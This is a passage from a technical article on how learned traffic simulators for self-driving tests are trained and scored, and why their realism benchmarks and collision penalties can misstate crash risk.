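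The formal guarantee is weaker than that result. It holds with a probability of about 96% and covers only the robot's average path, which can clear an obstacle even when some individual runs hit it. The comparison is also between two computer models, a set of simple equations and a detailed simulator called Gazebo. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that Gazebo is close to reality and leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work.

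## How traffic models learn from recordings, and what they get wrong

The crash estimate depends on the traffic model's step-by-step probabilities. Most current models work much like the language models behind chatbots, but they predict each road user's movement over the next fraction of a second instead of the next word. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a typical example, and many later models build on it.

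### From a recording to a rollout

SMART learns from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has about 487,000 training scenes. Each nine-second scene contains a map and the positions of road users, recorded ten times per second.

A traffic model that works like a language model needs a finite vocabulary of movements. SMART's developers cut the recorded tracks into half-second pieces, grouped similar pieces, and kept one example from each group as a token. One token might be half a second of gentle braking in a slight left turn. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of the published vocabulary as 2,048 movement tokens. To translate a recorded track, a program picks the token that ends closest to the recorded position, then starts the next token where the last one ended so that rounding errors don't accumulate. The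 program also cuts lanes into pieces of up to five metres and replaces each with the most similar of 1,024 standard shapes.

These tokens go into a transformer, the type of neural network that language models use. For each road user, it combines that road user's own past tokens with the nearby pieces of road and the movements of others within 50 metres. Its output is a probability for each of the 2,048 possible next movements. For every recorded track, training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

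$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\ln p_\theta\big(a_{t+1}\mid e_{\le t},\, r\big)$$

Here $a_{t+1}$ is the token the real driver took next, $e_{\le t}$ is the encoded movement so far, and $r$ is the nearby road. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to what the driver did. SMART also learns to predict the next piece of a lane from the pieces before it, which improves how it represents road geometry.

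Averaged over real driving, this loss equals the KL divergence per step plus a constant that reflects how unpredictable drivers are, so errors in rare events barely affect it either.

A rollout starts from one second of recorded history. The simulator draws one token for each road user from the predicted probabilities, moves them all forward by half a second, adds the new tokens to the history and repeats. Sixteen rounds give eight seconds of traffic. In a test, the driving system controls one of the cars, and the simulator adds that car's movements to the history along with those of the other road users.

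### Rare behaviour that the model averages away or never draws

Older models predicted a continuous movement instead of choosing from a list. Rahmani and colleagues note that such models typically minimise the squared error, for which the best prediction is the average. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path hits the obstacle. A model with tokens can give each side a probability of 50%.

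However, simulators often don't draw from the full list. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues kept only the 48 most likely movement tokens at each step, a number they chose because it scored well on their validation data. Every other token then has a probability of zero. Any trajectory that contains one of these tokens has a density ratio of zero, and no number of rollouts will produce it.

If real drivers choose a movement outside the model's 48 most likely ones once in 1,000 choices, a scene in which 20 road users each make 16 choices has a 27% chance of containing at least one such movement. Most of these would be harmless, because many of the movements on the full list are nearly identical. But an emergency stop or violent swerve with no warning sign in the history is likely to rank low. Drawing from the full list would restore such movements, along with implausible ones that the model also gives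 a little probability. Developers cut the list to make typical rollouts look better, which is the wrong criterion for a risk estimate.

### Drift into unfamiliar states

During training, the model always predicts from a recorded history, but in a rollout it predicts from a history produced by its own sampled predictions. A car may end up slightly closer to the kerb than any recorded driver was, which makes the next prediction slightly worse, and the errors grow. Researchers call this covariate shift. Wu and colleagues warn that it can lead to collisions or to cars leaving the map.

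Their remedy was to replace some tokens with similar ones during training, so that the model also learns from slightly wrong positions. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues turned this off because it worsened results on the Waymo data. They suspect that random noise produces many deviations that the model would never make.

Their own method, Closest Among Top-K (CAT-K), uses the deviations the model itself makes instead. It starts from the recorded scene and, at each step, picks from the model's 32 most likely tokens the one that puts the car closest to its recorded position. The training target is whichever of all 2,048 tokens would best bring the car back to the recorded path. The loss is the same as before, except that these targets replace the real driver's tokens.

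Rollouts need to stay close to the recording because a random one may turn right where the real driver turned left. Training the model to return to the recorded path would then teach it to cut across the junction. Fine-tuning on random rollouts made the model much worse, while CAT-K raised a model with 7 million parameters above a 102-million-parameter version of SMART on Waymo's public benchmark.

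CAT-K reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, found that abnormal behaviour still became more frequent as CAT-K rollouts went on. CAT-K also trains the model on constructed recoveries that no driver performed, so the model learns that drivers who stray from their path promptly return to it. Most do, but some real crashes begin when a distracted driver drifts out of the lane and doesn't correct, and this training probably makes such drivers rarer in simulation.

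### Road users who choose independently

Within each step, the simulator draws every road user's token separately. The probability of a combination of movements is the product of the individual probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(c_t \mid h_t, M) = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_\theta(c_t^i \mid h_t, M)$$

Here $c_t^i$ is the token for road user $i$, $h_t$ is the shared history, and $M$ is the map. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023) defend a similar design in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, arguing that road users are independent only given their shared past, so the model still captures how they interact. Real drivers also act without direct knowledge of each other's intentions.

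Drawing each driver's next move separately is justified only if the recorded history contains everything that drivers respond to, and it doesn't contain nods or waves. When two drivers reach a junction together, one may wave the other through. If each goes first half the time in the recordings, a model that draws their moves separately sends both into the junction in 25% of rollouts and neither in another 25%. At 30 kilometres per hour, each car travels about four metres before the next draw, when it can first react. Some of the resulting collisions would not happen on real roads.

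Diffusion models can avoid this problem by generating all road users' futures together. They start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, using a network trained to undo noise added to recordings. Since each step can adjust all the tracks jointly, the model can learn that exactly one of the two cars goes.

Current diffusion models have not fully achieved this. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) describes them as slow, weak at interactions and prone to getting worse over long rollouts. Developers often add guidance, which pushes each step towards obeying the rules. Guidance against collisions changes the learned distribution much as the collision penalties described below do.

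### Causes that the recording car did not detect

The recordings come from sensors on one car, which cannot detect everything that other drivers see. Wang and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes for an obstacle hidden from the recording car, so the data contain the braking but not the reason for it. A model trained on such data may learn to brake in circumstances that merely resemble the recorded ones, an error known as causal confusion.

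In a rollout, this produces cars that stop for no reason. A tested car that follows too closely may hit one of them, which adds crashes that real traffic would not cause. If the model has learned that braking often has no visible cause, its simulated cars may also brake too weakly when there is a visible cause, such as the tested car stopping in front of them.

### Recordings with almost no crashes

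The Waymo dataset probably contains hardly any real crashes. With an average of 20 moving cars per scene at 25 miles per hour, its training scenes cover about 610,000 vehicle miles. At two crashes per million miles, they would include about one. The model therefore has to learn how crashes happen almost entirely from driving without crashes.

Simulated traffic nevertheless collides often. Wang and colleagues counted how often all moving road users collided or left the road, in recordings and in rollouts of several models. GUMP is another token-based model, and R1Sim is a 2026 model that adds reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards. CRAFT is their own method for correcting an existing model.

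| Traffic | Road users that collide | Scenes with a collision | Road users that leave the road | Scenes in which someone leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings, replayed | 0.56% | 5.2% | 1.59% | 14.4% |
| GUMP | 4.06% | 36.3% | 3.80% | 26.9% |
| SMART | 3.13% | 15.1% | 2.52% | 19.1% |
| CAT-K | 3.41% | 15.7% | 2.54% | 19.5% |
| R1Sim | 3.36% | 15.5% | 2.23% | 16.3% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 2.46% | 10.8% | 2.26% | 16.6% |

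The collisions in the recordings cannot all be real. If 5.2% of the training scenes contained a crash, there would be about 25,000 crashes, when we would expect about one. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) points out that sensor noise can make recorded vehicles appear to collide or leave the road. The recorded collision rate is a poor target, because a model that matched it would be reproducing measurement errors. But errors in the recordings do not explain why SMART and CAT-K produce collisions in about 10 percentage points more scenes than appear in the recordings.

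The table also shows no benefit from CAT-K, which collides slightly more often than SMART, but other tests do. Chang and colleagues trained small versions of both models with only 200 tokens. CAT-K had a collision rate of 0.06 and an off-road rate of 0.09, compared with 0.17 and 0.13 for SMART. When Zhang, Karkus and colleagues used CAT-K to train a model that drove a single car, the collision rate fell from 5.7% to 4.2%. The effect on collisions evidently depends on the version of the model and on which road users are counted.

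Traffic models can still produce collisions when they take collisions into account in choosing movements. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) reports that 7.3% of road users collided and 6.1% left the road in rollouts of SIMPL-AR, a model with collision-aware selection.

### Training against collisions

Imitation training does not penalise collisions as such. A collision is a yes-or-no outcome of many steps, and Pei and colleagues explain that ordinary training methods cannot optimise such outcomes directly. Reinforcement learning can, by having the model drive in simulation, rewarding or penalising it for what happens, and making the actions that led to better results more likely.

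Zhang, Tu and colleagues combine reinforcement learning with imitation by solving

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathrm{KL}(P_\pi, P_E)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{P_\pi}[R]\ge 0$$

where $P_\pi$ is the distribution of simulated trajectories and $P_E$ that of human ones. The reward $R$ is −1 for each collision or departure from the road and 0 otherwise. Since it can never be positive, the constraint demands that there be none at all. Zhang, Tu and colleagues remark that this may not change the ideal solution, because human driving may be free of such events. That is a reasonable approximation for ordinary driving, but a crash estimate is about the exceptions.

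In practice, they add the penalty with a chosen weight, so some collisions remain. They trained on recorded motorway driving and on artificial scenarios with sudden cut-ins and hard braking. Compared with imitation alone, one typical setting reduced collisions from 0.89% to 0.38% in ordinary scenes and from 12.1% to 3.6% in the artificial ones. But the average distance from the recorded position after five seconds rose from 4.5 to 5.2 metres. A model trained on penalties alone avoided collisions by slowing down unnaturally.

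Nobody knows what percentage of human drivers would crash in those artificial scenarios. It could be closer to 3.6% or to 12.1%, or below both.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also affects how heavily a simulator is penalised for omitting rare behaviour. Imitation with SMART's loss averages over real driving, so giving zero probability to something that real drivers do makes the loss infinite. Zhang, Tu and colleagues average over simulated driving, so the penalty for omitting a behaviour with real probability $p$ is only $-\ln(1-p)$, or about a millionth of a nat for a one-in-a-million behaviour. In practice, they replace this divergence with the distance between simulated and recorded paths, which favours the middle of the range of human behaviour over its extremes.

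Pei and colleagues train their model, SMART-R1, using the Waymo benchmark's realism score as the reward. Collisions and departures from the road account for half the weight of that score. The score rewards agreement with the recordings, which contain so few collisions that this is nearly the same as rewarding the model for avoiding them. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version, and rounds of CAT-K training come before and after the reinforcement learning. Pei and colleagues say the final round restores the recorded distribution after reinforcement learning has shifted the model towards the score.

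Chang and colleagues' SPACeR relies more heavily on reinforcement learning. Its sim agents learn by driving among copies of themselves, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. A KL penalty keeps their behaviour close to that of a CAT-K model, which stands in for human behaviour. The SPACeR network has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as the CAT-K model, and runs about ten times faster. Chang and colleagues also tried rewarding the agents for actions that the CAT-K model considers likely. On its own, this reward made behaviour less diverse because it always favours the most common action, whereas the KL penalty preserved diversity.

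CRAFT leaves the original model unchanged and adds a second network that scores each candidate token. This network is trained on rollouts that a program has labelled by rules on safety, traffic law and plausible motion. The simulator then multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the token's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction.

### Whether penalties make the risk estimate worse

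A penalty could make simulated traffic look more realistic while making the risk estimate less accurate, if it suppresses real types of crash along with false ones. The mathematics supports this concern. When training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from an original model $Q$, the best possible result is

$$Q'(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,Q(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Here $\beta$ is the weight on staying close to the original model, so a larger value means a weaker correction.) If a crash costs $c$ and everything else costs nothing, the probability of every crash shrinks by the same factor, roughly $e^{-c/\beta}$. The formula does not distinguish a crash between two cars that the simulator sent into a junction at once from a crash caused by a driver looking at a phone.

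Even a correct total crash rate can then be misleading. For example, a model might produce realistic crashes at the real rate, plus 1,000 unrealistic ones for each. A penalty that makes all crashes 1,001 times rarer would bring the total down to the real rate. But only one in 1,001 of the remaining crashes would be realistic, and realistic crashes would be 1,001 times too rare.

Sim agents penalised for collisions may also avoid crashes that the tested car's mistakes would cause with real drivers. Suppose the car wrongly pulls out in front of someone once in 10,000 scenarios, and a real driver fails to avoid it one time in ten. The real crash risk is then 1 in 100,000. If the penalty has trained sim agents to fail only one time in 100, the simulated risk is 1 in a million.

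There are also good arguments for penalizing collisions. People try hard to avoid crashes, and a penalty teaches the model to avoid them in situations that the recordings do not cover. Without any correction, traffic that collides in 15% of nine-second scenes is useless for estimating absolute risk. In practice, training also stops short of the theoretical optimum. False crashes are so much more common than realistic ones in rollouts that the model may unlearn their causes first, and realistic crashes may be too rare for the penalty to act on them directly. Realistic crashes would still become rarer if the model learned to be more cautious in general.

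The available measurements suggest some distortion. CRAFT brought the distributions of speed and turning closer to the recordings, but made the distribution of distances to the nearest road user less accurate. That distribution's measured difference from the recordings rose by about 30%, from 0.0053 to 0.0069, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a preference for safer spacing. The change is small, but crash risk depends heavily on how closely vehicles pass each other. CRAFT's collision rate also remained well above that of the recordings, so matching the recorded rate would have required an even stronger correction.

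*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) provides a more extreme example with rule-based drivers. In a pilot test, a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model with default settings followed another car that braked. The two never collided, because the default settings keep very large gaps. The main experiment therefore used drivers ranging from timid to aggressive, to include the short gaps found in real traffic.

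To test whether their sim agents are useful for evaluating driving systems, Chang and colleagues ran 38 planning programs among replayed traffic, CAT-K agents and SPACeR agents, and compared the programs' scores. Scores with SPACeR agents correlated less with replay scores than scores with CAT-K agents did. The team interprets this as a sign that SPACeR agents react more realistically. But agents that give way too readily would also lower the correlation, and the experiment included no real crashes to show which explanation is right.

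A developer who penalises collisions therefore needs a target other than zero, ideally the real frequency of each type of crash. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* trains sim agents to produce a chosen type of collision and compares the vehicles' relative positions with those in real crashes. It also measures how many runs end in a collision and how many end in the chosen type, and treats higher numbers as better. Such a model can show what a realistic crash looks like, but developers have to get the frequency of crashes from crash statistics.

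## How the realism of simulated traffic is scored

Most developers of traffic models report their score in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge as evidence of realism. Before Waymo launched the challenge in 2023, researchers used various measures with known faults. Montali and colleagues point out that a simulator can reach a collision rate of zero if nobody in it moves. The average distance from the recorded path is also misleading, because it penalises a simulated driver for turning left where the real one turned right, even if both turns were equally likely.

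The score was designed to encourage simulators good enough for testing and training driving software. Realism is defined here as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. Estimating crash risk requires such a match, at least in the situations that lead to crashes. The score approximates the match in several steps, some of which matter a great deal for rare events.

### From 32 rollouts to one number

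According to the rules page for Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge, entrants receive a map and one second of recorded movement for each test scene. They run their simulators themselves and upload positions and headings for 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Each version must include every car, cyclist and pedestrian present at the start, up to 128 road users including the recording car. Waymo keeps the real continuation secret and scores about 44,500 scenes.

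Ideally, the score would be the log-likelihood that the simulator assigns to the real continuation. But 32 samples are far too few to estimate the likelihood of a whole scene, because a scene has so many dimensions, and some models can generate traffic without being able to compute its probability. Montali and colleagues therefore reduce each road user's movement to a few features, such as speed, and estimate the distribution of each feature by counting.

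Here is the calculation for one car's speed, with invented numbers. The 32 rollouts of 80 steps each give 2,560 simulated speeds. Suppose 10% of them are below 5 metres per second, 30% are between 5 and 10, and 60% are above 10. In the recording, the car spent 20 steps in the slowest range, 20 in the middle one and 40 in the fastest. Its score for speed is the geometric mean of the simulated probabilities over the 80 recorded steps:

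$$0.1^{20/80}\times 0.3^{20/80}\times 0.6^{40/80} \approx 0.32$$

The real calculation uses finer ranges and adds a small constant to every count, so that an empty range does not reduce the score to zero.

If all 32 rollouts had been exact copies of the recording, the three ranges would have held 25%, 25% and 50% of the speeds, and the score would have been 0.35. An exact copy scores below 1 because the calculation pools all the steps and ignores their order. Montali and colleagues chose this method so that a simulated driver can brake a second earlier than the real one without losing points. The ratio of 0.32 to 0.35 is $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence between the car's recorded and simulated speeds and equals 0.09 nats.

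Yes-or-no features, such as whether a car collides, are simpler to score. If the recorded car did not collide during the eight seconds but the simulated car did in 2 of 32 rollouts, the collision score is about 30/32, or 0.94.

The overall score is a weighted average over the features, which the benchmark then averages over all scenes. Pei and colleagues list the 2025 weights and the scores of their own model, SMART-R1:

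| Feature | Weight | Score of SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5% | 0.387 |
| Acceleration | 5% | 0.408 |
| Turning speed | 5% | 0.522 |
| Turning acceleration | 5% | 0.661 |
| Collision (yes or no) | 25% | 0.971 |
| Distance to nearest road user | 10% | 0.392 |
| Time to collision at current speeds | 10% | 0.830 |
| Leaving the road (yes or no) | 25% | 0.955 |
| Distance to road edge | 5% | 0.682 |
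| Running a red light (yes or no) | 5% | 0.982 |

Waymo added the red-light feature in 2025 and limited the time-to-collision feature to vehicles. It has also changed the weights. In 2023, collisions and departures from the road each counted twice as much as any other feature, and each now counts five times as much as speed. Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* also records a December 2023 correction to the collision and off-road calculations. Scores from different years are therefore not directly comparable. *RLFTSim* (2026), which trains another traffic model with the score as its reward, recalculates older results with the 2025 weights by assuming a perfect red-light score for every older model.

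### Where the leading models stand

Waymo has announced no formal competition for 2026 but is keeping the leaderboard open (*Challenges*). *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, July 2026) compares methods on the 2025 version of the score, and SMART-R1 ranks first. The table combines figures from that paper with those of Pei and colleagues. Constant velocity means that every road user keeps its initial speed and direction. VBD is a diffusion model.

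| Traffic | Motion (20%) | Interaction (45%) | Map (35%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.454 | 0.399 |
| VBD | 0.417 | 0.782 | 0.814 | 0.720 |
| SMART | 0.485 | 0.809 | 0.915 | 0.781 |
| CAT-K | 0.493 | 0.811 | 0.918 | 0.785 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.494 | 0.811 | 0.920 | 0.786 |
| Recording, copied 32 times | 0.557 | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.833 |

SMART-R1's realism score is 89% of the way from the constant-velocity score to the copied recording's score. The interaction features account for nearly half of the remaining gap. The eight models that Pei and colleagues compare score between 0.7814 and 0.7858, a range about a tenth as wide as the gap between the best of them and the recording.

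Rule-based traffic scores higher than one might expect. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, an established simulator whose cars follow formulas, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version. On the same version, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that SMART scored close to the recording in every group of features, while sim agents trained only on rewards scored about as well as the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model.

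A higher score does not necessarily mean fewer collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART scored 0.755. Sim agents that learned by driving among copies of themselves, with some human data to keep them human-like, scored 0.725 but collided less. SMART can make up for its collisions with more human-like movement. Fewer collisions may not be more realistic, since real drivers sometimes crash, and the overall score does not show which model's collision rate is closer to that of real drivers.

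### What a perfect simulator would score

The 0.833 in the table is the score of a program that copies the recorded future. Montali and colleagues treat this score as a practical upper bound, but a simulator that reproduced human behaviour perfectly would score lower, because people in the same situation do different things and Waymo has only one recorded future per scene.

Suppose 60% of drivers stop at a particular amber light and 40% drive on. For simplicity, suppose also that speed is the only feature scored and that the two choices fall into separate speed ranges. A perfect simulator has the car stop in 60% of rollouts. It scores 0.6 when the recorded driver stopped and 0.4 when the recorded driver drove on, for an average of 0.52. A simulator in which everyone always stops scores 1 in 60% of scenes and nearly 0 in the others, so its average is about 0.60, higher than the perfect simulator's.

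This happens because the benchmark averages probabilities over scenes. If it averaged their logarithms, as the ideal likelihood does, the perfect simulator would score highest. Varied rollouts still help in most scenes, because a driver's speed changes over eight seconds and every recorded step in a range that no rollout reached lowers the geometric mean. Montali and colleagues raised one model's score from 0.338 to 0.421 on the 2023 version just by letting its 32 rollouts differ. But nobody knows what a perfect simulator would score, or therefore how much of the gap between 0.786 and 0.833 better models could close.

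For crashes, the same averaging favours the wrong answer almost every time. Take a scene with one scored road user, who has a real probability $p$ of colliding, given the recorded second of history, and collides in a fraction $q$ of rollouts. The expected collision score, ignoring the small added constant, is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p - q\,(1-2p)$$

This expression is largest at $q = 0$ whenever $p$ is below one half. Eight seconds ahead, the probability of a real crash is almost never as high as one half, so a simulator that never produces crashes has a better expected score than one that produces them at the right rate.

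Rare crashes also change the score too little to notice. Through the collision feature, a simulator that produces a crash in one scene in a million scores about 0.00000025 points lower than one that never produces crashes, and the leaderboard reports only four decimal places. A simulator that produces 1,000 times too many crashes, or one per 1,000 scenes, loses about 0.00025 points, which is less than half the difference between the two best models that Pei and colleagues list. If one real scene in a million ends in a crash, the test set has a 96% chance of containing no crashes.

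### Cornelisse's critique

The recordings contain many apparent crashes. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, examined 5,000 random training scenes and found that 4.2% of recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road. She attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors. Both rates cover only the road users that the dataset marks for prediction, so they cannot be compared with rates for all moving road users.

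Cornelisse tested the effect of these errors by comparing two hypothetical drivers. One copies every recorded path, errors included. The other follows the same paths but counts as never colliding or leaving the road. The second driver, which she calls superhuman, scored 0.72, which would rank 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. This ranking is rough because she scored nine features on training scenes, while the leaderboard scores ten on test scenes.

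Her result is consistent with the calculation above, in which a simulator scores best if it never produces a crash, because the two cases differ in how predictable the events are. If two parked cars overlap in the recorded second because their outlines are slightly too large, they will almost certainly still overlap eight seconds later. Here $p$ is close to 1, so a simulator scores best by reproducing the false collision. A real crash caused by a driver who looks away can't be predicted from the recorded second, so a simulator scores best by leaving it out. The score therefore encourages developers to reproduce predictable labelling errors and omit unpredictable crashes, both of which make a crash estimate less accurate.

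Cornelisse also tested how the severity of failures affects the score. She started with scenes free of recorded collisions and departures from the road, where copies of the recording scored 0.82 and a driver making random movements scored 0.45. Adding one collision to each of the 32 rollouts lowered the copies' score to 0.57. Adding a collision at every step of a single rollout barely changed the score, because the benchmark only records whether a road user collided at all in each rollout. This is reasonable for counting crashes, since two cars that stay in contact for three seconds have crashed once. But it means that a light scrape and a head-on collision lower the score by the same amount, which matters if the failure of interest is an injury.

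Her objection to ignoring time is harder to answer. A driver who accelerates hard at the start of a scene can score as well as one who does so at the end, even if only one of them is approaching a crossing pedestrian. The flexibility that Montali and colleagues wanted is a drawback here, because whether two road users collide often depends on a difference of less than a second.

Cornelisse recommends measuring safety separately from human-likeness, and treating collisions and departures from the road as things that should not happen in normal driving. This makes sense for judging driving software, which is her main concern. But applied to the simulated traffic in a crash estimate, it would remove the human mistakes that the tested car has to cope with. Montali and colleagues make this point about entrants who designed their models to avoid collisions. They say this trims the tail of the distribution,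 because distracted drivers exist, and they suggest adding more recorded collisions and close calls to the data.

### Situations outside the test

Each feature has its own histogram, so the score does not measure whether the features occur in the right combinations. For example, a car might spend half of a scene at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind the car ahead, and the other half at 5 metres per second, 10 metres behind. If a simulator swapped the two distances, the car would follow at 10 metres when driving fast, but the histograms for speed and distance would stay the same. The time-to-collision feature would not change either if both cars were driving at the same speed, because the gap would not be closing. But if the car ahead braked at the higher speed, the simulated driver would have half a second to react instead of two.

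Only some simulated road users count towards the score, and Wang and colleagues note that the official selection favours those the recording car tracked for most of the eight seconds. The simulation leaves out road users who appear after the start, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked van. Montali and colleagues chose this simplification for the first version and planned to add new arrivals later, because driving software has to be careful near places where someone may emerge. Waymo's current rules still exclude them. In longer rollouts, simulated road users gradually drift into unfamiliar positions, but the eight-second limit leaves little time for this to happen.

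The benchmark's most serious omission for crash estimates may be that it never tests a traffic model with different driving software, even though Waymo requires the recording car's model to be separable from the traffic model. Entrants simulate the recording car with their own model, and the benchmark scores it, like any other road user, on how closely it matches the recording. A traffic model can therefore top the leaderboard without anyone having checked how its drivers respond to a car that brakes unusually early or hesitates at a junction. Montali and colleagues say that tests with driving software that entrants do not control would be valuable.

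Because entrants upload finished rollouts, Waymo also cannot easily check how they produced them. In 2023, the organisers read each team's report and found that some methods did not fully react at every step. One entry, Collision Avoidance Detour, generated whole futures in advance and drew new ones whenever it found a collision. Montali and colleagues warn that such filtering can remove collisions that the tested car caused, which would make the car look safer than it is. Some entries still use selection. Lu and colleagues, for example, report a score of 0.7145 for their model after choosing the best of 128 candidates, so the score reflects both the model and the selection step. A developer using such a model to estimate crash risk would need to know how it behaves without that step.

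### Comparing whole collections of scenarios

Some of these problems come from comparing 32 simulated futures with a single real one. The alternative is to compare a large collection of simulated scenarios with a large collection of real ones. The simplest version compares one feature at a time, such as speed, over the whole dataset, but Montali and colleagues found that such comparisons had limited sensitivity. Errors can cancel, for example when simulated cars are too slow on motorways and too fast in towns. Waymo's *Scenario Generation* describes an intermediate approach, used in a related challenge, in which the score pools all road users in a scene, so it does not matter which simulated car corresponds to which real one.

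A more thorough comparison treats each scenario as a single object. de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, measure the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated scenarios. They took 63 hours of driving by 20 people and extracted 1,150 cases in which the car ahead slowed down. They described each case by 53 numbers: the leading car's acceleration at 50 moments, its initial speed, the time gap to the following car, and the duration. They used 80% of the cases to build a statistical model and generated 10,000 new cases from it.

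A generator could get a good score just by repeating the cases it was built from. To discourage this, the scenario representativeness metric adds a penalty:

$$M = D(\text{test},\text{new}) + \beta\,\big[D(\text{test},\text{new}) - D(\text{training},\text{new})\big]$$

Here $D$ is the Wasserstein distance between two collections, and the test cases are the 20% that the team held back. The bracket is large when the new cases resemble the training cases much more than the test cases. Lower values of $M$ are better. Repeating the training cases scored 0.967 and the statistical model scored 0.843, although the two were about equally far from the test cases. A cruder model that assumed a fixed shape for the braking curve scored 2.65.

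De Gelder and colleagues checked the metric on artificial data, where they could generate enough test cases to measure the distance to the true distribution much more accurately. With $\beta$ at about 0.25, the metric's correlation with that distance was 0.992 for braking scenarios, up from 0.974 without the penalty. For cut-ins, with only 289 real cases to start from, the correlation rose from 0.824 to 0.987. They do not know why 0.25 works well, and the best value may differ for other data.

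Because the metric compares complete scenarios, it would detect the swapped following distances that separate histograms miss. It also doesn't give a better score to a simulator in which everyone stops at the amber light. However, the scenarios follow fixed paths, so the study did not test whether other drivers react correctly to the tested car.

The Wasserstein distance is also too insensitive to show whether rare events are missing. If a violent cut-in should occur once in a million scenarios and lies 10 units away from any ordinary one, leaving it out changes the distance by about 0.00001. The random error in the published values of $M$ is up to 0.005 for braking scenarios and 0.008 for cut-ins. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that their generator is unlikely to produce emergency braking or reckless cut-ins if the recordings contain none.

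## Whether simulated traffic crashes as often as real traffic

Realism scores hardly depend on how often simulated traffic crashes, so some researchers count the crashes and compare them with real crash records. The count depends heavily on the traffic model. In *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) put the same simulated self-driving car into two kinds of motorway traffic, for 5 million runs of 400 metres each. The car had 276 accidents in traffic based on recordings and none in SUMO, a simulator whose drivers follow formulas.

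The second kind of traffic was a naturalistic driving environment, meaning simulated traffic built to match the frequencies of real human driving. Yan and colleagues used about 8,200 hours of recorded driving to count how often drivers accelerated, braked or changed lanes at each combination of speed, gap and relative speed. Each simulated driver then chose actions at random according to these frequencies. Small errors accumulated until the simulated speeds no longer matched the recorded ones, so the team calculated the smallest change to the frequencies that would make the long-run distribution of speeds match the recorded one.

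Neither result is a validated crash rate. The runs cover about 1.24 million miles, and a car that crashes twice per million miles has an 8% chance of driving that far without a crash. The absence of crashes in SUMO is therefore weak evidence by itself, but Yan and colleagues point out that SUMO's drivers are designed to avoid accidents. The 276 accidents amount to about 220 per million miles, around a hundred times the human rate. The tested car, which followed two simple formulas, may have driven badly. The simulated drivers may also have been unrealistic, since they could not brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can do on a dry road, and they completed every lane change in one second. Separating these explanations would require real crashes to compare with.

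### Large deviations are more common than a normal distribution allows

SMART and similar learned models collide far too often, but many older traffic models crash too rarely. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the older models do so because they assume the wrong distribution for unusual behaviour.

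Their neural network takes in the last 2.4 seconds of traffic and predicts a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds later, as an average $\hat y$ and a standard deviation $\hat\gamma$. They then measure how far the real acceleration $y$ was from the prediction:

$$\sigma = \frac{y-\hat y}{\hat\gamma}$$

Suppose the network predicts braking at 0.5 metres per second squared, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the driver actually brakes at 1.7. The driver's braking is then six standard deviations above the prediction.

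Many traffic models assume that these deviations follow a normal distribution, in which a deviation of more than five standard deviations has a probability of about 6 in 10 million. Chen and colleagues examined recordings of human drivers and automated cars from the United States, Europe and China. On average, deviations that large were about 71,000 times as common as the normal distribution predicts. They propose a shifted power law instead:

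$$P(|\sigma|>s) = \left(1+\frac{s}{a}\right)^{1/k}$$

Here $a$ sets the scale, and $k$ is a negative number that controls how slowly the probability falls as deviations grow. When $a$ is fixed at 5 and $k$ is −0.21, its average for human drivers, the probability of a deviation above 5 is 3.7%, and the probability of one above 50 is about 1 in 90,000. In a normal distribution, the probability of a deviation above 50 is less than $10^{-500}$.

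The power law fits the large deviations well. On average, they were 0.88 times as common as it predicts. Two other heavy-tailed distributions, Laplace and Student's t, underestimated their frequency by factors of about 3.5 to 27.

Chen and colleagues simulated traffic on German motorways, using either a normal distribution or a power law to generate each driver's deviations. With the normal distribution, there were no crashes in 35.3 million miles, whereas the real rate of about 2 per million miles would have produced about 70. With the power law, the rate was 3.1 per million miles. They did not use crash records to adjust the model, so this rate was a prediction.

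The experiment also illustrates that KL divergence is a poor guide to crash risk. For acceleration and braking on these motorways, the average divergence from the recorded deviations was almost the same for the normal distribution (0.31), which produced no crashes, as for the power law (0.29), which produced them at a plausible rate.

### Weak points of the power-law result

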